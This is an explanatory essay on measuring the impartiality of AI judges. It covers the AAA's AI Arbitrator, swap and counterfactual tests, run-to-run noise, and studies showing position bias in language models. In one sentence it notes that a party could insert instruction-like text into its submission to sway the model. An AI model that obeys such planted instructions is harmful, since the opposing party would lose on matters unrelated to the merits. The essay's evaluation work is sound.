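# Impartiality of AI systems that decide disputes between competing parties

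## What impartiality requires, and where AI already decides disputes

An adjudicator decides a dispute between parties who want opposite results. This may be a judge, an arbitrator whom the parties have agreed to use instead of a court, or, in recent years, an AI system. Impartiality requires that the decision depend only on the merits of the case.

A customer disputes a $180 card charge from an online shop, saying the boots she ordered never came. The shop responds with a courier's record that marks the parcel as delivered on a Tuesday afternoon. She sends in the parcel log from her building's front desk, which has no entry for that day. Someone has to decide whether she gets her money back.

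The merits here are the courier's record, the desk log, the terms of sale and whichever rule determines who has to prove delivery. Her name, the order in which the adjudicator reads the two statements, and a lawyer's polishing of the shop's reply are irrelevant. An impartial adjudicator decides on the merits, so changing irrelevant features of the parties or their presentation does not change the result. Let D(m, z) be the winner when the merits are m and the irrelevant features are z. Impartiality requires that D(m, z) = D(m, z′) for any z and z′, and also that D depends on m. The second condition excludes rules such as "the customer always wins", which satisfies the first condition but does not depend on the merits.

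Sorting features into m and z is the hard part, and it is a legal question. Suppose the shop has had forty other disputes before the same adjudicator this year. That history is irrelevant if it only makes the shop familiar to the adjudicator, but it is evidence if the same courier had marked a missing parcel as delivered in thirty of those disputes. Any measurement of partiality depends on such a sorting, so anyone who rejects the sorting can reject the measurement.

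### Accuracy, consistency and win rates

Impartiality is different from other virtues it can be mistaken for, such as accuracy. Suppose shops are in the right in 90 of every 100 disputes like this one. An adjudicator who always finds for the shop, without opening the file, gets 90 right. A careful adjudicator who misreads the evidence in 15 cases, regardless of whose evidence it is, gets 85 right. The first is more accurate but not impartial, because the ten customers who deserved a refund had no chance of getting one.

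This matters for AI because "shops usually win" is the sort of pattern that a system trained on past decisions can pick up. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) says that if past arbitration awards (arbitrators' decisions) consistently favoured certain clauses or industry practices, a model trained on them may do the same in new drafts. This is hard to check because most awards are confidential, so outsiders can't read them.

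Consistency means giving the same answer when the same case comes back, which doesn't guarantee impartiality. An adjudicator that always finds for the side it reads first will be consistent as long as the order stays the same, even though it is biased. An adjudicator can also give varying answers on close cases without favouring either side.

Equal win rates are an even worse guide to impartiality. If the shop must prove delivery and has no proof in 70 out of 100 cases, customers should win at least those 70, and an even split would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Companies also tend to refund the claims they expect to lose, so the disputes that reach a decision are not a random sample. If a company wins 80% of them, the win rate alone doesn't show whether the adjudicator favors the company or the company paid the weak cases early.

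### Natural justice, and the appearance of bias

Courts in England, and in the countries that took over its common law, have long applied two procedural rules that lawyers call natural justice. One is that nobody may judge their own case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) the House of Lords set aside a decree in favour of a canal company because the Lord Chancellor, who had made it, owned shares in the company. It did so even though the law lords did not believe the shares had influenced him at all. In the dispute over the boots, the rule would apply if the card issuer made the decision and also had to pay for the refund.

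The other rule is to hear both sides. Each party must know the case against it and have a fair chance to answer, and the adjudicator must not rely on material that one side never saw. A customer who never sees the courier's record cannot point out that it gives the wrong street number. The rule guarantees only the opportunity to answer, so a party that stays silent can still lose.

The *Dimes* case also shows the difference between actual and apparent bias. Actual bias means that something irrelevant influenced the decision. Apparent bias means that the circumstances would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt the adjudicator's impartiality, whether or not the adjudicator was actually biased. English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. In the United States, a federal judge must withdraw from a case if the judge's impartiality "might reasonably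 be questioned", and the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award for "evident partiality". The law relies so heavily on appearances partly because actual bias is very hard to prove. A judge's motives are private, and nobody can repeat the trial with the parties' names swapped to see whether the outcome changes.

Testers can run the same dispute through an AI system a hundred times at little cost, changing one feature, and measure whether irrelevant features affect the decision. With a human judge, such effects can mostly only be suspected. It is less clear whether a lawyer would call them "bias". A model that favours whichever side is presented first has no financial stake in the outcome and no grudge, but the effect on the other side is much the same. A model might also pass every such test and still appear partial because its maker, or a paying customer, is on one side of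 the dispute.

### What a model receives and returns

An AI judge is a language model that someone has asked to pick the winner of a dispute or comparison, whether or not a human confirms the result. A language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it piece by piece, at each step computing how probable each possible next piece is. When it acts as a judge, it receives the whole case as one text. For the boots, this text would begin with instructions to decide whether the customer is owed a refund, require the seller to prove delivery, and give reasons before naming the winner. The facts would follow, then one party's statement, then the other's, with the exhibits pasted in. The model would continue the text with some reasons and a winner.

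Much of what can go wrong follows from this format. One side has to come first. The parties' names and writing style appear in the same text as the evidence, since there is no separate channel for exhibits. Whoever writes the instructions frames the question, and a party can slip a sentence that looks like an instruction into its own submission. Most systems also choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same input can produce different winners on different runs. Researchers have used roughly this bare format in experiments, for instance to have several models judge 99 customer disputes.

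For larger disputes, developers split the work into steps, so that one call to the model extracts the claims, another summarises the exhibits and a third drafts a decision from the summaries. Each step depends on what the previous one kept. If a summary omits the parcel log, the drafting step may never receive it, and the customer goes unheard on that point even though she filed everything on time.

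### The AI Arbitrator

The clearest public example of AI in this role is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that has administered arbitrations since 1926. The AAA opened it on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The law firm Akin Gump reports in *International Arbitration* (2026) that the AAA used more than 1,500 awards and developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), describes a "multi-agent architecture", in which several AI components share the work.

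The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the description on its website, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, together give the following sequence:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and where the parties' contract provides for AAA arbitration the case goes to the ordinary, human version.
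2. The claimant submits its argument and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. A respondent with a counterclaim gets one more reply on that. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.
3. The system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and builds a timeline and an account of the case. The parties check all this and comment on it.
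4. The system sets out the key issues and then analyses them. The human arbitrator edits the list of issues and gives feedback on the analyses.
5. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs. After that only clerical and calculation errors are open to correction.

The AI Arbitrator also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The human arbitrator must disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the system picks a replacement. Gorer adds that the system proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for the parties to review. The rules contain no equivalent duty to disclose or right to object for the AI.

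In one respect, this process meets the duty to hear both sides better than ordinary arbitration does. In ordinary arbitration, a party rarely finds out how the arbitrator understood its brief until the award arrives, while here each side can correct the summary. But the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. They wouldn't see a human arbitrator's drafts either, but here the human who signs the award has started from a reasoned text that already names a winner, and the losing side has had no chance to answer it.

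The AAA's two descriptions of the division of labour are in some tension. On its website, the AAA states that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Under its rules, the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. Both descriptions can be true, but the one in the rules is more informative, and it is the reason to count the system as an AI judge. If an irrelevant feature tips the preliminary decision, the human has to notice and undo it. Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be "high-risk" even if a human signs the decision. Akin Gump points out that the category covers systems that help a judicial authority apply the law to the facts, and similar uses in arbitration.

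The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has widened the tool's scope slightly since the launch. The rules as amended in February 2026 apply to any two-party dispute on the platform and don't mention construction. In July, the AAA's *Release Notes* still limited the tool to claims for money and excluded binding arbitration in California. By early December 2026, the AAA appears to have opened the tool to commercial cases too, although the savings it advertises are for construction.

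The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the tool had issued no awards as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The July notes list repairs to the screens that display final awards, which suggests that somebody was using that stage by then, if only for tests or non-binding cases. The advertised savings (20–25% less time, 35–45% less cost) deserve some caution because they were in circulation before the first award, so they must originally have come from trials or projections. The time figure also conflicts with the AAA's other forecast, that a case of 60 to 75 days would shrink to 30 to 45, a cut of 40 to 50%.

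The same release notes show how software faults can undermine the duty to hear both sides. One known fault, which can hurt only claimants, could make the case page show that the claimant had filed no position statement when it had. The AAA asked affected users to get in touch so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything. Another fault, since repaired, could let the award stage draw on an unfinished analysis of the issues. The notes don't give frequencies, and the human arbitrator may well have caught any resulting errors.

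### Courts, agencies and unannounced use

The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the same technology but takes a submission from only one party and returns a non-binding prediction. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, a statement from June 2026, the American Arbitration Association insists on keeping the two products separate. It is right to, because a tool that hears only one side can help that side plan but can't adjudicate. JAMS, the AAA's main American competitor, had done much less with AI by February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) mentions AI transcription and a set of guidelines for cases about AI.

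Public bodies have also adopted AI tools that leave the final decision to a human official, as at the AAA. In 2024 Nevada's employment department contracted with Google for a system that uses hearing transcripts to draft decisions on unemployment benefits, which a human referee then checks. The same year, the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a system based on a language model that assists its judges from the filing of a case to the drafting of the judgment. Unlike the AAA, an agency or a court can adopt such a tool without the parties' agreement.

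Some adjudicators simply consult a chatbot. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from paying for therapy. He told the parties he had done so and quoted its answers in his ruling against the health insurer. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an AAA arbitrator of having used ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. A federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without ruling on whether the accusation was true or what would follow if it were. A Canadian decision has since set aside an award for overreliance on AI, as Law360 reports in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Nobody knows how common the practice is. Arbitration is confidential, as Bloomberg Government notes, and a party who doesn't know that a model was used in the decision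 has no reason to ask which side's brief it received first.

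## How partiality is measured

Nearly all tests of partiality change one thing that should make no difference, hold everything else fixed, and count how often the result changes. For example, anyone who can rerun the model can find out whether the order of the briefs mattered by submitting them again in reverse order. If D(m, z) is the winner the model picks in a dispute with merits m and irrelevant features z, and z′ is the changed version of z, then the flip rate is the share of all disputes in which D(m, z) and D(m, z′) differ.

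One test for partiality swaps the order of two texts and checks whether the system still picks the same winner. It needs no answer key, because if the winner changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, a study of models that compare news summaries. A system that passes may still be partial, since one that always ruled for the customer would pass too.

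### The swap test

A swap test checks whether the order in which the sides are presented affects who wins. In a dispute between a customer and a shop over a pair of boots, for example, the tester submits the file with the customer's statement first and records the winner by name. The tester then submits the file with the shop's statement first, using a fresh session so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. The instructions, exhibits and wording stay the same. The tester repeats this with many disputes, because one proves little.

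Two details can spoil a test that swaps the order of the parties' statements. If the file calls whoever comes first "Party A", the label moves with the position, and the tester can't tell a preference for first place from a preference for the letter A. A reply that begins "as the customer admits above" makes no sense at the top of the file, so the tester has to edit it or use statements that don't refer to each other.

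Suppose two models, X and Y, each judge the same 100 disputes in both orders.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same party wins in both orders | 70 | 70 |
| First-presented side wins both times | 22 | 15 |
| Second-presented side wins both times | 8 | 15 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the 200 decisions won by the first-presented side | 57% | 50% |

The party presented first won 114 of the 200 rulings, or 57%. The 70 consistent disputes contribute one such win each, because the same party won both when presented first and when presented second. The 22 disputes in which both rulings favored the party presented first contribute two each, and the 8 in which both favored the party presented second contribute none.

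To check whether Model X favours the first-presented side, the tester looks only at the 30 disputes that flipped. If neither position had an advantage, each of these would be as likely to go to the first side as to the second. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, would then occur with a probability of about 0.016 (an exact binomial test). Running the same test on all 200 decisions, 114 of which went to the first side, gives about 0.056. This is a mistake because 140 of those decisions come from the consistent disputes, which split evenly by construction and only make a preference for either position harder to detect.

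Models X and Y have the same flip rate. With each model, reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 30 of 100 disputes, so neither is impartial in the sense used here. Model X has a systematic lean toward the party that goes first, so a party that knows this can try to go first. Model Y is unstable but has no lean, so a party can't gain an advantage by choosing its place in the order.

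Models differ in how often the order of presentation changes their decisions and in how strongly they favour one position. In the summary comparisons of *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave 908 order-dependent results. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave 142, of which 68 favoured the second slot and 38 the first. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reversed the order of the parties in appeals that had divided the judges. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, changed its winner in 58% of trials on its minimal reasoning setting, but a tester who checked only how often it chose each position would have missed this, because it chose the first-presented side 51% of the time.

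### Counterfactual edits

Swapping leaves every word of each statement intact. To test most other features, the tester has to rewrite something, and this is a counterfactual edit. Take the name of the customer who ordered the boots:

1. The tester writes two versions of the file that differ only in her name. The name has to change everywhere, including in the exhibits, because a parcel log with the old name on it would turn an irrelevant edit into a problem of evidence.
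2. The model decides both versions in separate sessions, with the statements in the same order.
3. The tester counts the disputes that she wins only under one name and those that she wins only under the other. The sum gives the flip rate and the imbalance gives the lean, and the binomial test works as before.

The edit can also change facts that might influence the adjudicator emotionally. In *Judge AI* (2026), models decided the same criminal appeal with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. This change affected the decisions of several newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction.

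Changing only the irrelevant feature is harder than it looks. A tester who gives a defendant a sick child to make him sympathetic may also give him a legal argument about his sentence. Names suggest age and origin as well as gender.

Almost any change in the text can tip a close case. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), models changed their answers to questions of legal interpretation when researchers reworded the questions without altering their content. So if 8% of results flip when a tester changes a customer's name from a man's to a woman's, the tester should also try replacing one man's name with another. If 7% flip then too, gender has little to do with it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes similar controls. Inserting random strings of characters and repeating the same input each changed between 2% and 9% of leading models' verdicts.

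### Noise, and what it does to a flip rate

With repeated inputs, as in that study, a model's answers vary from run to run, so some flips in a swap test would have happened without the swap.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models decide the same legal case the same way each time. It used 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, on the assumption that such cases are hard. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that the models being tested would be less likely to recognise it. Three leading models of the time then decided each case 20 times. They were set to a "temperature" of zero, which minimises the role of chance in choosing each next piece of text and in theory makes the output repeatable.

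Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cause is uncertain because the models are proprietary. One possible cause is tiny rounding differences, which depend on which server handles the request and the order in which it adds numbers. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to the same arguments.

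A question counts as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. Gemini 1.5 was unstable on 50.4% of the 500 questions, but two of its runs picked at random would disagree on between 5% and 27% of them, depending on how the answers split. The lower range is the relevant one for a swap test, which also compares two runs.

Researchers often instead publish c, the share of runs in which a model gives its usual answer. In a single dispute with two possible winners, two identical runs disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), since one must give the usual answer and the other must not. If c is only known as an average over many disputes, the rate of disagreement lies between 1 − c and 2c(1 − c). The lower bound holds because the usual answer comes up at least half the time, so 2c is at least 1 in every dispute. The upper bound holds because the curve 2c(1 − c) bends downwards, so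 variation in c between disputes can only reduce the average rate of disagreement.

If c is 90%, for instance, two identical runs disagree in 10% to 18% of cases. They disagree in 18% if every dispute splits 90 to 10, and in 10% if 80 of every 100 disputes always come out the same way and the other 20 split 50 to 50.

This range is the noise baseline for a flip rate. If Models X and Y both have a c of 80%, noise alone would produce a flip rate of 20% to 32%, which could account for all of Model Y's 30%. Noise wouldn't explain Model X's lean, because random flips favour the second-presented side as often as the first. If c is 95%, the baseline is at most 9.5%, so Model Y's flips can't all be noise. The order must also be affecting its decisions, helping the first side in some disputes and the second in others.

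Suttle and Lillis provide figures for comparing how often results flip when the parties are reversed with how often they would flip from noise alone. Given the facts and the legal question but no arguments, the large commercial models in their study returned their usual answer in 89% to 97% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget did so in 97% of runs, so noise should flip 3% to 6% of its results, but reversing the parties flipped 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with a large budget, returned its usual answer in 92% of runs, so noise should flip 8% to 15%. Reversing the parties flipped 11%, which noise could explain entirely. The comparison is rough because the noise test left out the arguments and the reversal test included them, and arguments may well make a model more or less steady.

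A better way to measure noise is to repeat the exact prompt and count how often the verdict changes, as Zarei and colleagues did. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical runs, while swapping the summaries flipped 45% to 47% of pairs, so noise could explain few of those flips. GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical runs and flipped 21% to 26% of pairs when the summaries were swapped, so more than half of its flips could be noise.

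### Are newer models steadier?

Some models give consistent verdicts when they judge the same case repeatedly, but the differences between models are large. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four models ten times each at temperature zero on standard comparisons of chatbot answers. Between 0.13% and about 10% of the pairs of runs disagreed, depending on the model and the set of questions. On the questions where a model changed its verdict at least once, 30% to 40% of the pairs disagreed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus gave Thai bar-exam essays almost identical marks each time, while the marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied slightly. Outside law, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found at least 95.5% agreement over five runs for each of twelve models.

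The term "flip rate" has several meanings in this literature. Ayyagari uses it for the share of pairs of identical runs that disagree. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses it for the share of runs that disagree with the majority, which is 1 − c, and reports an average of 13.6% over 50 repeats per question. By the lower bound above, two runs on the same question would disagree at least that often on average. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the figure probably includes some order effects as well as noise.

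Giving the same answer to a repeated request is not evidence that a model is impartial. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, read contracts and gave the same answers every time the researchers repeated a request unchanged. When they arranged the request differently, up to 24 of its 90 answers changed. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a model can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming more sensitive to wording. Consistency on identical requests makes it easier to interpret the changes that appear when a request is altered, but it doesn't make those changes rarer.

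### What a tie option does to the figures

If the model may declare a tie instead of naming a winner, a swap test can produce a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The tester then has to decide whether that counts as a flip.

Whether a study counts changes to or from a tie as flips can reverse its conclusion. In one of the set-ups tested by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27.1% of pairs when the order was swapped and it had to choose a winner. With a tie option, it reversed its verdict on 12.8% of pairs and declared a tie in only one of the two orders on another 26.4%. The tie option therefore cut the flip rate by about half if only reversals count, but raised it to 39.2% if changes to or from a tie also count. Ayyagari counts those changes as flips. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which studies models that look for bias in texts, counts changes from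 "none" to a verdict separately from changes in the other direction, and tests whether the two balance. This seems more informative, since a single total doesn't show which way the results moved.

Merely offering a tie as an option can also change a model's flip rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet in that set-up the option raised its flip rate from 53.2% to 69.8%.

The forced choice is usually the more relevant test for adjudication. A court that finds the evidence on the boots evenly balanced can't declare a tie, so it applies the burden of proof and the shop loses. An AI judge with a tie option needs a similar instruction for resolving ties, and the tester should then count the resulting winners.

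### Close cases flip more

An irrelevant factor, such as which party goes first, changes the result mainly when the two sides are nearly level. Suppose that going first multiplies a party's odds of winning by about 1.65. An even chance of winning then rises to 62%, but a 97% chance rises only to about 98%. Random variation between runs also affects close cases most. Two runs disagree half the time on an even case, but only about 6% of the time on a case that one party wins in 97 runs out of 100.

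Two studies suggest that AI judges change their verdicts more often in close cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev estimated the probability that an answer met a criterion. Every verdict that changed over five identical passes had an average probability between 40% and 60%. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Shi, Ma and colleagues found that after the order of the answers was swapped, 15 mostly older models kept their choice more often when one answer was clearly better.

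But a case that is close for a model may not be close for people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 41% of the texts that divided human annotators, and on 11% of the others. Several other models showed no such difference. In the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, all three models were unstable on only 24 of the same questions, compared with 11 or 12 expected by chance, so the models were mostly unstable on different questions.

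A flip rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of disputes. Appeals that split the judges will produce more flips than routine claims about missing parcels, and a set of easy disputes can hide a model's bias entirely. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, shuffled the answers to multiple-choice questions and could detect order effects only where a model got roughly 60% to 95% right. For models above that range, Tamba treats the lack of an effect as "not measurable" rather than "unbiased". The same caution applies to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of decisions, with no detectable effect of sympathy. This is good evidence that sympathy doesn't override a legal answer the models can find, but weaker evidence about disputes that the law doesn't settle.

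Results depend so heavily on the choice of disputes, prompt and model that a tester can get almost any result by trying enough combinations. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates towards it. Some versions showed a strong effect, some none, and some the reverse. Vaccaro proposes that researchers publish the full design before they collect data. This would be most valuable when the tester works for the company that sells the AI judge.

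### Why real outcomes are not enough

Examining an adjudicator's past decisions would be simpler, but even a large gap in win rates between two groups can have a cause other than partiality.

An arbitration body can treat like cases alike and still produce different win rates for two groups, if the groups bring different mixes of claims. Suppose the body hears two kinds of claims, and claimants win 90% of those over well-documented debts and 40% of those over poor service, whoever they are. If 60 of every 100 claims by companies that appear often before the body concern documented debts, these companies win 54 of those and 16 of the other 40, or 70% overall. If only 20 of every 100 claims by newcomers concern documented debts, newcomers win 18 of those and 32 of the other 80, or 50% overall.

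Partiality can be measured by comparing like cases, but case files seldom record everything that makes two cases alike. *Silicon Formalism* gives this as a reason to use experiments, where the tester can vary a legally irrelevant fact and design the case so that the lawful result is known in advance. Another reason applies only to AI models, which may have seen the published judgment in training and may recall the outcome instead of deciding the case.

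One weakness of experiments is that a five-paragraph summary leaves out most of what a judge would read. A tester can reduce this problem by taking a real file that the model hasn't seen and changing one feature. Experiments are almost the only way to measure the effect of which side goes first. Claimants normally do, so if they win 57% of real cases, that may be because they spoke first or because people tend to sue when they have a good case. Running the same files in both orders can separate the two explanations, but collecting more judgments in the usual order can't.

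## The order in which the sides are presented

Suttle and Lillis provide the fullest evidence on presentation order in legal disputes. They had AI judges decide real appeals with the parties presented in both orders.

### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted disputes that the law doesn't clearly settle, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. A model summarized the facts and arguments of each case and stated the central legal question.

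Four other models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote five arguments for each side of each case from the facts alone, and five more after also reading the real lawyers' arguments. This produced 1,200 arguments of varying quality.

In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each from a different advocate. It had to decide as a court in the relevant country would and name the winner on the last line. Most of the 20 judge configurations came in pairs that used the same model, one with more reasoning and one with less. All 20 configurations together decided 24,000 trials.

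### What happened when the parties changed places

To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments reversed. They chose this pair of advocates because it had the largest gap in persuasiveness. A clearly better argument should win from either position, so more evenly matched advocates would probably have produced more changed decisions. The reversal also separates a preference for the first party from agreement with the real court, because the side that won in court was always the first party in the original trials.

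Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the configuration. The table shows eight of the 20 configurations. For each, it gives the range of changes that run-to-run noise alone would produce, calculated from the configuration's consistency as in the previous section. The last two columns are derived from the published shares, which correspond to 116 trials per configuration.

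| Judge | Winner changed | Expected from noise | Changed trials where the first side won both times | Changed trials where the second side won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, large reasoning budget | 11% | 8–15% | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, large reasoning budget | 18% | 3–6% | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 22% | 11–20% | 2 | 23 |
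| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24% | 12–21% | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 6–11% | 4 | 26 |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 29–41% | 11 | 33 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% | 35 | 32 |

Fifteen of the 20 configurations changed the winner more often than noise would explain, one of them only barely. The exceptions were both settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 on low reasoning, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, and Magistral Small. The noise baseline is rough because Suttle and Lillis measured consistency without any arguments in the file. A better baseline could change the conclusion for configurations close to the limit of what noise would explain, but probably not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where adding the arguments would have to triple the noise to account for the result.

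With a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5-nano changed the winner less often when the order of the sides changed (31%, down from 58%), but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B did so slightly more often.

Suttle and Lillis also name eight configurations that favour one position, but their figures support only seven, because Gemini's choices were almost evenly split. They ran the significance test on all decisions, not just the changed ones, which makes a preference for one position harder to detect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget, they report a probability of 0.057, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. But the side presented second won both times in 18 of the 21 trials in which order changed the winner. If neither position had an advantage, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.0015. When only the changed trials are counted,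 about twelve of the 20 configurations favour one position, with eight favouring the side presented second and four the side presented first.

Noise could account for Magistral Small's 38%, but not for the fact that three-quarters of the changes went to the side presented second.

### Order effects outside law

Most research on order effects has tested models on comparing pieces of writing. The measured rates of position bias vary so widely that a single figure means little without the details of the test.

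The effect of order depends heavily on how similar the two texts are. In April 2026, @LechMazur posted a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model changed its choice in 45% of decisive pairs when the order was reversed, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. A model choosing at random would change its choice in 50%, so GPT-5.4 must often have chosen by position. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its decisions when the answers were swapped.

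The pairs in the older study by Shi and colleagues came from different models and varied more in quality. The best judges in that study, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed their choice in 18% of pairs on a general benchmark when the order was swapped. Both gave their usual answer in at least 96% of repeated runs, so random variation between runs explains at most 8 of those 18 percentage points.

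In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino gave five models questions in Italian, each with one right and one wrong answer, and varied the difficulty by including or omitting a passage that contained the right answer. With the passage, the order of the answers changed the accuracy of four of the models by at most about two percentage points. Without it, Gemini 1.5 chose correctly 77% of the time when the right answer came first and 61% when it came second.

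Reversing the order of two answers sometimes changes the verdict when the model can barely distinguish the better one. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The models were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference. Where order changed the verdict, their original verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Random variation did not appear to cause the changes, since repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while reversing them changed between 19 and 47.

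The direction of the lean is harder to predict. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on average, on every criterion and in every language tested. With English texts, they stuck to the first position in 19% of comparisons and to the second in 2%. But in *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini stuck to the second position in 273 pairs of summaries and to the first in 27. A single model's lean can also vary between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no lean on one of the two benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used, and a clear lean towards the second answer on the other.

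The layout of the material can reverse which position a model favours. Zarei and colleagues asked four models to choose between two summaries of a news article, and placed the article either before or after both summaries. When the models could not declare a tie, swapping the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the model favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in 52% of pairs and whichever came second in 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%.

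The facts and exhibits in a legal file can likewise come before or after the parties' statements. If the same pattern holds for legal files, someone could help one side just by moving the courier's record and the parcel log to the end.

Labruna and colleagues tested the comparison most relevant to adjudication, which is between rival arguments. They took 807 pairs of replies from an online forum where people invite others to challenge their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the person's mind and a similar one had not. All five models picked the successful reply far more often when it came second. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, picked it 82% of the time when it came second and 30% when it came first. Most of the configurations that showed a lean in Suttle and Lillis's trial also favoured the side presented second. This isn't a general rule, though. In *AI Safety via Debate is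 Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

### Possible causes inside the model

Part of the explanation is how language models process text. A model divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of tokens. Most language models use causal masking, which limits this mixture to the token itself and the tokens before it.

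If the customer's statement about the boots comes first, the model processes the shop's reply in light of her statement, but not her statement in light of the reply. It can draw on both only when processing text that comes after them, including its own reasons.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal masking increases the influence of early text over successive layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds two mechanisms that counteract this. Residual connections carry each token's existing content forward alongside the new mixture that attention produces, and the encoding of distance between tokens often gives more weight to nearby text.

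As a small example of how these forces interact, suppose a text has three blocks, and each block divides its attention equally between itself and any earlier blocks. After one layer, the last block draws a third of its content from each of the three. After two layers, it draws 61% from the first block, 28% from the middle one and 11% from itself, because the middle block has already absorbed part of the first. If a residual connection also preserves half of each block's content in every layer, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle block has the least influence.

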